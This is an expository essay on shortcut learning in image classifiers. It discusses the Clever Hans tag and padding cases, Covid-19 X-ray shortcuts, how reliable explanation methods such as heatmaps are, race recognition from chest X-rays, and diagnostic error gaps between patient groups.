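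In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared five ways of correcting a model that has learned a shortcut. To make the conditions realistic, they used few images and a shortcut almost as dominant in the validation data as in the training data. Developers use validation data to choose a model's settings. Four of the methods need to know which group each image belongs to. Delzer and Bender tried these with the true groups and with groups that a program had inferred from heatmaps, but the program did poorly when the features were complex or the groups very unequal in size. The validation data also contained too few of the rare cases to be a reliable guide for choosing between versions of a model.

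Methods that use explanations generally did better than those that do not, and the most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, the one that needs no groups. A program alters each image just enough to change the model's answer, and a teacher checks whether the correct answer has changed too. If the model's answer changes to "smiling" because a watermark has become bolder, the teacher labels the person as still not smiling, and the altered image goes into the training data with that label. The teacher can be a human expert, but for large experiments researchers can instead use an unbiased model, which a hospital that needed the method would not have.

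This somewhat supports explanationism, because the method finds the suspicious feature by examining the model. But the teacher only has to know what a smile looks like. Nobody has to suspect the watermark beforehand or understand how the network uses it.

### Knowing the model or knowing the hospital

Step 5 is the weakest part of the argument from 2ⁿ combinations. Gururangan and colleagues needed to know that a correct answer depends on both sentences. McCoy and colleagues could have found their three rules by counting training examples, and Wang and colleagues could draw on long experience of how people write multiple-choice questions. Pfungst needed only to suspect that the questioner mattered. In each case the useful knowledge was about the task or what usually accompanied the right answers, and a tester could have had it before anyone trained the model or the horse.

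This knowledge can be hard to get. Grote and colleagues note that people often know too little about causes in a field to distinguish a spurious relationship from a meaningful one. They say that making models robust in practice takes trial and error, combining expert knowledge, outside data, explanation methods and repeated retraining. An explanation of the model would not always help. A developer who learns that a network responds to a faint pattern in the lung still has to find out whether the pattern is associated with pneumonia at other hospitals.

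Broad tests partly make up for not knowing which clues to suspect. Asadi and colleagues believe that some of the clues in their benchmarks are too well hidden for anyone to find by hand, but removing the whole image was enough to show that such clues existed. This worked because the clues were in the text and the evidence was in the image. But a scanner's traces are in the same pixels as the lung, so nobody can remove the lung and leave the traces unchanged. The developer could instead test the model on scans from other manufacturers' machines. If she does not think of this, a heatmap that is bright in the empty corners of the scan might give her the idea.

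## What explanation methods find and miss

A developer who has run out of ideas for tests can examine the model itself. An explanation method estimates which parts of an input, or which internal features, a model's output depends on. Explanationists would have a good reason to ask for such a method if it could expose a shortcut nobody had thought to test for. Some methods have done this, but mostly for shortcuts that people can see, in images that contain them.

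### Sharing out the score

A heatmap colours each part of an image by how much it contributed to the model's output. One way to calculate it, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the output score and works backwards. A neural network computes its score in layers of units, and each unit adds up what it receives from the layer before. The method divides each unit's share of the score among the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions:

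share of unit i = sum over units j of (contribution of i to j / all contributions to j) × share of j.

At the end, the shares of all the pixels add up to the score. Suppose a tiny network gives a scan a pneumonia score of 10, with 6 coming from hidden unit A and 4 from hidden unit B. The marker supplied three-quarters of A's input and one-quarter of B's, and the lung sign supplied the rest. The marker's share is then

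0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 4 = 5.5,

and the lung sign's share is 4.5, so the marker is slightly brighter on the heatmap. That doesn't settle what the network would answer without the marker. If painting it out simply removed its share, the score would fall to 4.5, and the answer would change only if the cut-off lay between 4.5 and 10.

Many other methods use gradients, which measure how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. A pixel can have a large share of the score but a small gradient, so two heatmaps of the same decision can differ even if both are calculated correctly.

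### The tag on the horse pictures

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network that had already learned from a much larger collection. The other was an older type, a Fisher vector classifier, which summarizes the edges and textures in different areas of a picture. On horses they were almost equally good, with average precisions of 81.6 and 80.5 percent. (Average precision measures how well a model ranks pictures that contain the object above pictures that don't.)

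The network's heatmaps were bright on the horse and rider, while the older classifier's were often brightest in the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag at the bottom, usually on the left. When the researchers edited the tag out of a horse picture, the older classifier no longer recognized the horse, but the network's answer hardly changed. They then pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, and the older classifier detected a horse.

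The edits are better evidence than the heatmaps because they show that the tag made the difference in those pictures. They do not show how much of the classifier's success came from the tag, and four-fifths of the horse pictures had no tag. In many of those, the classifier used hurdles and other signs of show jumping. Similarly, it recognized boats mainly by the water, and it labeled a picture of a shipwreck on land "aeroplane".

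Lapuschkin and colleagues note that the tag went unnoticed for almost a decade, and they take this as clear evidence that people cannot analyse a model just by observing its behaviour. That conclusion is too strong, because covering the corners of the pictures or testing the classifier on horses from another source could have exposed the problem. But apparently nobody had thought of doing either, and the heatmaps gave the researchers a reason to look at the corner.

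### Sorting thousands of heatmaps

Nobody can study a heatmap for every image, and a small sample may not include the shortcut. Someone who checked ten random horse pictures from this collection would see no tag about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰).

Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed a procedure called spectral relevance analysis, which groups the heatmaps automatically:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image in the category.
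2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same size and shape.
3. Group them so that heatmaps in the same group resemble one another more than they resemble the rest.
4. Check whether the groups are well separated. The grouping calculation produces a series of numbers called eigenvalues, and a large jump between two successive eigenvalues indicates clear groups.
5. Show the groups to a person, who decides whether each one reflects a sensible way to recognize the object.

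The procedure sorted the heatmaps for the older classifier's horse pictures into four groups. In one group, the heatmaps were bright on the horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and similar objects. In the other two, they were bright on the tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. The procedure could not determine that these last two groups reflected the same shortcut, or that a tag is a bad reason to call something a horse.

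The procedure also found a shortcut in the neural network, which had until then seemed the sounder of the two classifiers. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the others by repeating their border pixels. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand without noticing the shortcut. When they changed the padding, the network's output changed considerably.

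This is good evidence that examining a model can uncover a shortcut nobody suspected. The procedure worked here because the filling always lay at the edges and only some aeroplane pictures needed much of it, so their heatmaps formed a distinct group. If a model used the same feature in the same place in every image, the heatmaps would form a single group and none would look unusual. A scanner's faint trace, spread over the whole X-ray, might not produce a recognizable pattern.

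### Covid-19 from two sources

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, questioned how those groups had collected their data. Scans of infected patients were scarce, so developers took them from one source and scans of uninfected patients from another. As a result, any consistent difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. Unlike Waterbirds, these collections contained no exceptions. In an account by the Allen School (2021), the researchers' computer science department at the University of Washington, Janizek explains that the usual corrections for misleading associations do not work when the association is perfect.

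The researchers built one dataset in the same way and a second that they expected to contain fewer shortcuts:

| | X-rays with Covid-19 | X-rays without Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 408, from publications and websites, various countries | 112,120, from one US hospital |
| Dataset II | 1,596, from several hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain | 96,270, from one hospital in Valencia, over a different period |

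The researchers trained networks on each dataset and tested them on held-back scans from both. The networks trained on Dataset I did very well on scans from Dataset I but lost half their predictive performance on Dataset II. Performance was measured by AUC, so "half" presumably refers to the advantage over guessing, which means an AUC of 0.98 would fall to 0.74. The networks trained on Dataset II also did well on their own data and badly on the other dataset, even though all the Dataset II scans came from one region.

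The researchers tested other possible causes of the drop. Simpler models did no better on the outside scans. The two datasets might also have posed different tasks. Scans printed in publications probably show clear signs of Covid-19, whereas the positive labels in Dataset II came from laboratory tests, and some of those patients may have had normal-looking lungs. But the drop remained when the researchers counted a Dataset II scan as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

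They then computed heatmaps by a method called expected gradients. It compares a scan x with many reference scans x′, in this case training scans without Covid-19, and follows the score as one image gradually blends into the other:

importance of pixel i = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (gradient of the score for pixel i, at a random point between x′ and x).

The heatmaps were sometimes bright in the lungs, but often they were also bright, or bright only, in places where radiologists don't normally look for Covid-19: the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, the bottom corners, the diaphragm and the area around the shoulders. Janizek told the Allen School that a model might appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems become clear only over many images.

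Next, the researchers trained two image-generating networks, one to make negative scans look positive and the other to do the reverse. Each had to produce images that another network could not distinguish from real ones, and a scan converted by one and then the other had to end up roughly as it started. The generators altered the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed side markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. The Covid-19 classifiers consistently put the altered images in the target category.

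These images show how the two sources differ, including in some signs of disease, but they don't show which of those differences the classifiers used. The generators changed lungs, markers and borders together, so the output of a classifier that used only the lungs might have changed too.

The strongest evidence about particular features came from editing them one at a time. The researchers swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative scan. As a control, they swapped 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size.

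| Edit | Change in log-odds of Covid-19 | Effect on the odds | Random edits with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative scan gets the positive scan's marker | +13.85 | About a million times higher | 4 of 1,000 |
| Positive scan gets the negative scan's marker | −5.63 | About 280 times lower | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative scan's shoulders moved to the top corners | +6.57 | About 710 times higher | 4 of 1,000 |

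The last column is derived from the paper's p-values, which the researchers calculated as (r + 1)/(n + 1), where r is the number of the n random edits that had a larger effect. The random edits matter as a control because any clumsy edit might change a network's output. These figures come from individual scans, and even a huge change in the odds may not change the answer if the network originally gave it a very high probability. The edits show that the networks responded to markers and shoulder position. The test on outside scans shows that their performance depended heavily on features that did not carry over, but it does not identify those features. Neither result relies on the heatmaps as evidence, although the researchers used them to choose what to edit.

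DeGrave and colleagues also warn that the outside test may have been too lenient. The positioning difference existed in both datasets, so a network could use it and still do well on outside scans. Other networks could detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. If either feature correlated with the diagnosis in both, it could also raise the outside score, though the Covid-19 networks did not necessarily use it. The researchers conclude that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the Covid-19 networks' performance. Half of that performance had already disappeared on outside scans, so the conclusion follows if shortcuts accounted for all of the lost half and at least some of the rest.

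### A shortcut the user does not suspect

Lapuschkin's and DeGrave's teams were experts looking for faults. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanation methods would alert someone who did not know what to look for. They trained models to sort children's hand X-rays by stage of development, knee X-rays by signs of arthritis, and dog photographs by breed. They planted a shortcut by adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one category.

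They then checked that each model had learned the shortcut. They added the tag to images that a model had put in other categories, and counted the model as relying on the tag if more than 85 percent of those images moved into the tagged category. They counted a model as normal if the figure was below 10 percent for every category and every planted feature. The researchers therefore already knew the right explanation for these models, which developers seldom do.

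They tested three kinds of explanation method:

- Four methods that produce heatmaps from gradients: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation.
- TCAV, which scores how strongly a category depends on a concept. The user defines the concept by supplying examples of it.
- Influence functions, which rank the training images by how much they affected the model's treatment of a new image.

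To judge the heatmaps, the researchers used a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They counted 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They compared each heatmap of a tagged image with an ideal one in which only the tag was bright.

| Method | Hand X-rays, model uses tag | Hand X-rays, model ignores tag | Dogs, model uses tag | Dogs, model ignores tag |
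|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps usually highlighted the tag when a model used it, but they also highlighted it when the model ignored it. For the dog photographs, the heatmaps in the two cases were almost indistinguishable, and the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better for the model that ignored it. None of the methods reliably showed that a model depended on the blurred background.

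This seems to conflict with a mathematical guarantee, cited by DeGrave and colleagues, that integrated gradients and their own related method give no importance to pixels that don't matter. But a model may respond slightly to a tag without the tag ever changing its answer. DeGrave and colleagues also coloured their heatmaps by percentile, so the most important pixels in each would look bright even if none mattered much.

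Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the methods would alert a user who doesn't suspect the tag. They compared heatmaps of untagged images from models that used the tag and models that did not, reasoning that if the two sets looked alike, nothing would alert the user. They concluded that the methods failed this test for the tag and the stripes. For three of the four methods, though, the similarity in the tag comparisons was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak or barely above weak on their own scale, so the heatmaps did differ. That difference would still be little help to a developer who had only one of the models, because she would have no other heatmaps to compare, and the heatmaps of two sound models might differ as well.

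*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful about the same problem. According to its subtitle, some of these methods may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a way to compare how well all types of explanation method do this. Both views could be right, because explanations may contain information about a hidden shortcut that a program can measure but a person looking at them can't interpret.

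Lapuschkin and colleagues' discovery of the padding is also consistent with these results, because their images contained it, whereas Adebayo and colleagues' unsuspecting user saw only images without the tag. A developer who takes her images from the training hospital will probably see tagged ones, but she may not if she uses a clean set of test images.

### Two hundred judges

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

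| Shown with the classifier's answers | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| No explanation | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, no method led people to reject the shortcut models. Even with a warning, only the group that saw concept scores had a median rating below the middle of the scale. The researchers conclude that people cannot rely on these tools to find a shortcut they do not already suspect.

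The explanations had some use. Among people who had not been warned, those who saw heatmaps or concept scores rated the shortcut model one point below the normal one, while those who saw no explanation gave both a 4. People who saw the influential training images gave a median rating of 3 in every condition, which suggests general caution. The students in the husky experiment did much better, but their explanations isolated the snow in a few well-chosen pictures.

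TCAV's success with the warned group also shows its main limitation, which is that somebody has to supply the concept. When the researchers compared only the scores for ordinary medical concepts, they found no significant difference between models that used the tag and those that did not. A developer who thinks to test the concept "hospital tag" could test the model equally well by pasting a tag onto some scans.

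### When the heatmap looks right

A heatmap shows which parts of an image a model relied on, but it may not show which features of those parts mattered. If the heatmap is bright over the lungs, the model could be responding to signs of infection or to the image contrast typical of one kind of machine.

*Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a system by Bassi and Attux that used one network to pick out the lungs and another to classify them. Its heatmaps highlighted areas that radiologists consider important for Covid-19. Yet the system performed differently on internal and external data, a sign that bias from the datasets remained. Isolating the lungs could remove a marker at the edge of the scan, but not a difference in contrast that affects the lungs too. The heatmaps were also bound to look more reasonable once the rest of the body was removed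 from the image.

Developers can look for such differences in the data without explaining any model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks trained to respond to one image property, such as sharpness or contrast, and then applied to collections of Covid-19 X-rays. If a network that responds only to sharpness can distinguish positive from negative scans, with an AUC clearly different from 0.5, then sharpness is available as a shortcut. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This method finds properties that would leave no bright spot on a heatmap, but somebody has to think of each property first, and the method does not show that a given model uses it.

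### Explaining the explanation method

Grote and colleagues raise the more general problem that explanation methods can themselves be unreliable. People can design inputs that fool them, they can be wrong, and different methods can disagree about the same model. Anyone who uses one to decide whether a classifier is reliable therefore also needs to check the method. If that check requires another explanation, that explanation needs checking too, and so on without end.

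The regress is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that only an explanation can establish reliability. It is less serious if testing can show that the explanation method is reliable, as Adebayo and colleagues tried to do by planting shortcuts. More insight would not have replaced their experiment. The mathematics of a gradient is completely known, but it took a test to find out how often the resulting heatmaps highlight a tag that a model ignores.

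Such a test has the same weakness as any other. A method that finds planted tags may still miss the shortcuts that arise in real hospitals. But even an imperfect error rate is useful. Suppose one model in five relies on a marker, and a heatmap highlights the marker for 80 percent of the models that rely on it and 50 percent of those that don't. If the heatmap for a new model highlights the marker, the probability that the model relies on it is

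0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.29,

which is only slightly higher than the 20 percent the developer started with.

Using several methods may help. Schuster and Boge (2025) propose in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that different methods should agree on a trustworthy explanation in comparable contexts. In the example, if four methods make independent errors and all four highlight the marker, the probability rises from 29 to 62 percent. If they always make the same errors, it stays at 29 percent however many agree. Adebayo and colleagues found that all four gradient-based methods tended to highlight a tag that the model ignored, so shared errors are a concern.

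Schuster and Boge acknowledge that all methods can agree on a wrong explanation, so they first require each method to give consistent results when applied in distinct but related ways. This should expose a heatmap that changes completely after a trivial change to the scan, but not one that highlights every tag, because that error is consistent.

They also discuss a trade-off that affects the search for rare shortcuts. A complete description of a network would be accurate but far too long to understand, so a useful explanation has to leave things out. One way to express the aim is to minimize

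a × (difference between the explanation and the model) + b × (length of the explanation),

where a and b reflect how much accuracy and brevity matter. If a model uses a marker in only one scan in 500, leaving the marker out makes the explanation shorter and barely less accurate. A developer looking for faults therefore needs a longer explanation than a doctor who wants the general idea.

### Treating an explanation as a hypothesis

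A bright marker on a heatmap is more useful if the developer treats it as a claim to test. In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) argue that the outputs of explanation methods should meet the same standard as scientific explanations, including testability.

DeGrave and colleagues' work fits this description well. The heatmaps suggested that the networks used side markers. If so, swapping the markers should change the output more than swapping random patches would, and it did. If it had not, the researchers would have had to give up the hypothesis, however bright the markers were on the heatmaps. Such a test largely deals with the regress in practice, because its result is the same whether the hypothesis came from a reliable heatmap, an unreliable one or a guess.

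Whether the marker is a bad feature to use is a separate hypothesis about hospitals. Boge and Mosig likewise distinguish explaining how a model works from explaining what in the world makes it succeed. For example, the physicists who removed a particle's mass from their data learned what information the network had been using, but not how it stored or computed that information. Knowing what information a model uses is often enough to detect shortcuts.

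Their main example of why explanations matter is scurvy. In the eighteenth century James Lind showed by experiment that lemons cured it, and from 1797 the British navy gave sailors a daily ration. The remedy then failed repeatedly, and for more than a century nobody could explain why. Boiling the juice or storing it in copper had weakened it, and West Indian limes had replaced Mediterranean lemons. The discovery of vitamin C explained the failures and made a cheap synthetic remedy possible.

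The lemon ration resembles a model that succeeds in its first hospital and fails after a change that seemed harmless. Better testing could have caught both failures. The navy, for instance, could have tried boiled juice on a few patients before sending it to sea. But it had no reason to test boiling in particular, and knowing about vitamin C would have given it one. An explanation that has passed tests can therefore help people predict which untested changes will matter. A heatmap seldom helps in this way, since it may highlight a marker without showing why radiographers put it there.

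### Switching off internal features

Heatmaps explain a model's decision by marking parts of its input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead use methods from neuroscience to test experimentally which parts of the network contribute to the decision. Grote and colleagues call this approach promising but young, and warn that anyone who insists on knowing a model's internal properties may, in the short term, be unable to assess its reliability.

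Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used such methods to remove unintended features from a classifier. The classifier was trained to distinguish professors from nurses using short biographies, but all the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women. Because a single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, the researchers used additional networks to separate the model's internal activity into more interpretable features. A person then examined the features that most affected the classifier's answers and switched off those judged to be about gender. Afterward, the classifier relied much less on gender and was better at identifying the professions of female professors and male nurses.

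Editing has an important advantage over training methods that infer groups from a model's errors, because it worked here even though the training data contained no exceptions to the shortcut. The person supplied the missing information that gender was irrelevant to the task. In principle, the same approach could help with Covid-19 data in which every positive scan comes from one source, as long as the network has also learned something about lungs.

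The experiment is weaker evidence that people can find shortcuts they don't suspect, because the researchers had built the link with gender into the data and knew there was a shortcut to find. A stricter test would follow Adebayo and colleagues, giving the internal features to people who don't know about the planted shortcut. It would also include some normal classifiers to see how often people raise false alarms.

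People must also be able to tell what a feature responds to. This is easy if it responds to words such as "she" and "her". But if it responds to traces left by one manufacturer's scanner, a radiologist who looks at the scans that activate it most strongly may see only ordinary chests. The developer could find the connection by comparing the feature's activations with the hospital's record of which machine took each scan, but only if she thought to check the machines.

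## Patient race and other signals clinicians cannot see

In 2022 researchers showed that neural networks can recognize a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists had thought almost impossible. Nobody has yet identified which feature of the image makes this possible. The finding has led to many experiments on what patient information networks extract from images and whether they use it in a diagnosis.

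### Recognizing race from an X-ray

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from three large collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford, and a private collection from Emory University. On held-out X-rays from the collection they were trained on, the networks had AUCs between 0.94 and 0.99. On the other two collections, the AUCs for Asian, Black and White patients were still between 0.91 and 0.98. Networks also predicted race from other kinds of image, with AUCs of 0.81 for mammograms, about 0.9 for X-rays of the hand and neck, and between 0.87 and 0.96 for chest CT scans.

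Radiologists do not seem to have this ability. For *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, three radiologists with more than ten years' experience each judged the race, sex and age of patients from 480 chest X-rays. The study describes the demographic information in a foundation model as "beyond human levels". But the radiologists had no training in the task, whereas researchers had trained a small classifier on the model's internal numbers to do it. The comparison shows that ordinary clinical experience does not teach people to see the signal, but they might still be able to learn.

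### Looking for the signal

Gichoya and colleagues tried to find the signal by checking whether race could be predicted from other facts about the patients and by altering the images to see when the networks failed.

| What the researchers tried | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density alone | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease labels alone | 0.61 (MIMIC-CXR), 0.57 (CheXpert) |
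| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 |
| Only X-rays with no disease finding | 0.91 to 0.95 |
| X-rays with the brightest areas clipped, to hide bone density | 0.96 (MIMIC-CXR), 0.94 (CheXpert) |
| X-rays with added noise | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blurred X-rays | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| X-rays with the areas marked by heatmaps covered | 0.67 or more |

None of the facts about patients, even in combination, predicted race nearly as well as the images did. Adding noise, blurring the images and covering the marked areas all reduced the score, but the networks still did much better than guessing. Reducing the resolution made little difference down to 160 by 160 pixels, and even at 4 by 4 the images contained some information about race.

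The researchers also tested the networks on filtered images. Removing fine detail lowered performance considerably once the images were badly degraded. When the researchers removed coarse structure instead, the networks still did well on images that the radiologists on the team could not recognize as X-rays. The signal is therefore present in both coarse structure and fine detail.

Cropping did not locate the signal either. The networks recognized race better from the area outside the lungs than from the lungs, and better still from the whole image. When the researchers divided the X-rays into nine squares, removing any one square made little difference, and in most cases the networks did almost as well with a single square as with the whole image. Zech and colleagues had likewise found that many separate parts of an X-ray each identified the hospital, so covering one part proves little in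 such cases.

Gichoya and colleagues concluded that proxies and differences in imaging did not explain the result. They had some evidence for this, since networks trained on images from a single machine or hospital site also recognized race. But they assumed that hospitals had taken the X-rays in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert in the same way for patients of every race, and later work has cast doubt on that assumption.

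### Where the signal comes from

In 2024 Lotter traced part of the signal to the way hospitals take X-rays. According to Sutariya and Petersen's summary in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), Lotter showed that technical factors such as the view contribute substantially to race recognition. The view is the direction in which the beam passes through the chest. It often depends on whether a patient can stand or needs a portable machine at the bedside, so it can vary between groups that differ in how ill they are or which department treats them. Sutariya and Petersen also cite work by Burns and colleagues, who recognized race using only a count of how many pixels had each shade of grey. Such a count contains no information about shapes, which helps explain why heatmaps had no particular region to highlight.

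Ultrasound videos of the heart gave a different result. According to *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex from them accurately, including at other institutions. They predicted race less accurately, and their accuracy dropped at other institutions. The study's experiments suggest that the networks predicted race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large populations.

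*RadDiff* (2026) goes further and attributes race recognition in medical images largely to non-biological causes. The researchers trained a network on 15,000 chest X-rays, split equally among White, Asian and Black patients. They selected X-rays of White and Asian patients that the network classified with more than 95 percent confidence, then used their system to describe in words how the two sets differed. Like DeGrave and colleagues' artificial images, these descriptions do not show which differences the network used.

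A successful prediction from a medical image may tell us little about the body, as a study by Hill and colleagues shows. They trained a network to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoided eating refried beans. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that the network was moderately accurate, that its heatmaps were spurious, and that the task should have been impossible if the network had any real understanding. But the network needs only a correlation between diet and something visible in the image. If people in two regions eat differently and their clinics use different X-ray machines, the network could predict diet from traces the machines leave in the images. The heatmaps would then mark parts of the knee, and a reader might invent an explanation linking beans to cartilage.

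The evidence so far suggests that models use several sources of information to recognise race from X-rays, some of them technical. One technical source is the view from which the X-ray is taken, and the distribution of greys also carries some of the information. Nobody has shown how much of the signal would remain if every hospital took X-rays in the same way, so it is too early to conclude that the signal is entirely technical, or that whatever remained would be biological.

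### Why encoding is not use

A network can contain information about race without using it to diagnose disease. Researchers say that a model encodes race if someone can recover race from its internal numbers, and that it uses race if that information affects its answer.

To test for encoding, researchers usually proceed as follows:

1. They train a network to detect disease.
2. They freeze every layer except the last, which combines the network's internal numbers into a disease score.
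3. They replace the last layer with a new one and train it to predict race.
4. If it succeeds, they conclude that the internal numbers encode race.

Success at step 4 does not show that the original last layer used race. Suppose that a network summarizes each scan in two numbers,

h₁ = d + r and h₂ = d − r,

where d depends only on the disease and r only on race. The original last layer calculates (h₁ + h₂)/2, which equals d. The new one calculates (h₁ − h₂)/2, which equals r. Both numbers contain information about race, and the disease score depends on both, but race cancels out of the score completely.

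In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) showed how uninformative the test can be. They applied it to four networks, two of which had not been trained on medical images.

| What the network had learned before the test | AUC, White | AUC, Asian | AUC, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, from all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
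| Disease, from White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| To classify everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random parameters) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Race was as easy to recover from the internal numbers of the network trained only on photographs of everyday objects, not X-rays, as from those of the disease models. Recovering race from a disease model is therefore weak evidence about what the model learned from its medical training. Failing to recover it would have been more informative, because a model cannot use information it does not encode.

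For comparison, Glocker and colleagues trained another network on disease, sex and race at once. It recognized race much better, with an average AUC about 0.17 higher than the test achieved on the disease model. The two scores might have been closer if the disease model had relied heavily on race. They also plotted the internal numbers and found no obvious pattern linking race to the directions that separated ill patients from healthy ones. But statistical tests showed some differences between racial groups in the disease scores, so the researchers concluded only that they had no strong evidence that the models used race.

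Some models may encode more of this information than others. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* found larger differences between racial groups in the internal representations of a chest X-ray foundation model than in those of a model trained on CheXpert.

### Changing the signal

To find out whether a model uses a signal such as race, researchers have to change only that signal and see whether the model's answers change. They can easily do this with a hospital tag by painting it out or pasting it onto another scan, but race is hard to test this way because nobody knows what to edit in the picture.

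Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, edited the internal numbers instead. They worked with six foundation models and 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. For each of 24 patient characteristics, they subtracted whatever part of the internal numbers a linear formula could predict from that characteristic. They then retrained a disease classifier on what was left and calculated

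dependence = AUC before removal − AUC after removal.

| Characteristic | AUC for recovering it | Average loss of AUC for disease after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was the hardest of the three to recover but mattered most to the disease predictions, about 12 times as much as race. This is good evidence that the strength of an encoded signal is a poor guide to how much a classifier depends on it. Characteristics tended to matter more when they were more strongly associated with the disease in the hospital's records.

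The experiment does not rule out that race made a difference. The subtraction removed only what a linear formula could capture, and a more flexible model could still recover race from the remainder with an AUC of 0.91. When Kim and colleagues tried a nonlinear removal on five of the characteristics, race and sex still mattered least, though their effects were not quite zero. Retraining shows how well a classifier can do without the removed information, but the earlier classifier might have used that information anyway. AUC can also miss some uses of the information, because adding a fixed amount to the score of every patient in a group changes which of those patients the model flags but leaves the AUC within that group unchanged.

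Another approach changes the strength of the signal during training. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown and colleagues check whether models that encode a characteristic more strongly also have larger gaps in errors between groups. If they do, the models probably use the characteristic or something closely tied to it. Zech and colleagues used similar reasoning earlier when they varied how well the hospital predicted pneumonia and measured how the network's scores changed. Neither method requires locating the signal in the image.

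### Counting errors by group

A hospital can also measure how often a model is wrong about patients of each race. A 2021 study by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, found that models reading chest X-rays wrongly called ill patients healthy more often when the patients were Black, Hispanic, female, younger or insured by Medicaid, the US public programme for people on low incomes.

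Glocker and colleagues found the same kind of gap. On MIMIC-CXR, their model wrongly answered "no finding" for 25 percent of Black patients' scans that did show something, compared with 19 percent for White patients. The groups also differed in age and in how common each disease was. When the researchers resampled the test scans to even out these differences, the figures became 21 and 20 percent. On CheXpert, the gap for "no finding" disappeared. But gaps remained for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The table gives the results for that condition on the original MIMIC-CXR test scans; the last three rows can be calculated from the first three.

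| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with an effusion | 27% | 17% |
| Effusions the model found | 84% | 79% |
| Other scans it wrongly flagged | 22% | 15% |
| "Effusion" outputs that were right | 59% | 52% |
| "No effusion" outputs that were right | 93% | 95% |
| All outputs that were right | 80% | 84% |

The model was right more often about Black patients overall, but it missed more of their effusions, and its positive outputs for them were less often correct. A reliabilist who asks whether a doctor's beliefs are less reliable for one group therefore has to specify which beliefs. The distinction matters because missed effusions and false alarms harm patients differently.

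Such gaps can arise even when a model distinguishes ill patients from healthy ones equally well in both groups. Suppose one group's scores are normally distributed around 0 for healthy patients and around 2 for ill patients, each with a standard deviation of 1. In a second group, every score is 0.5 higher. The AUC is 0.92 in both groups. If the hospital flags every patient who scores above 1.16, it finds 80 percent of ill patients in the first group and wrongly flags 12 percent of healthy ones. In the second group, it finds 91 percent and wrongly flags 25 percent.

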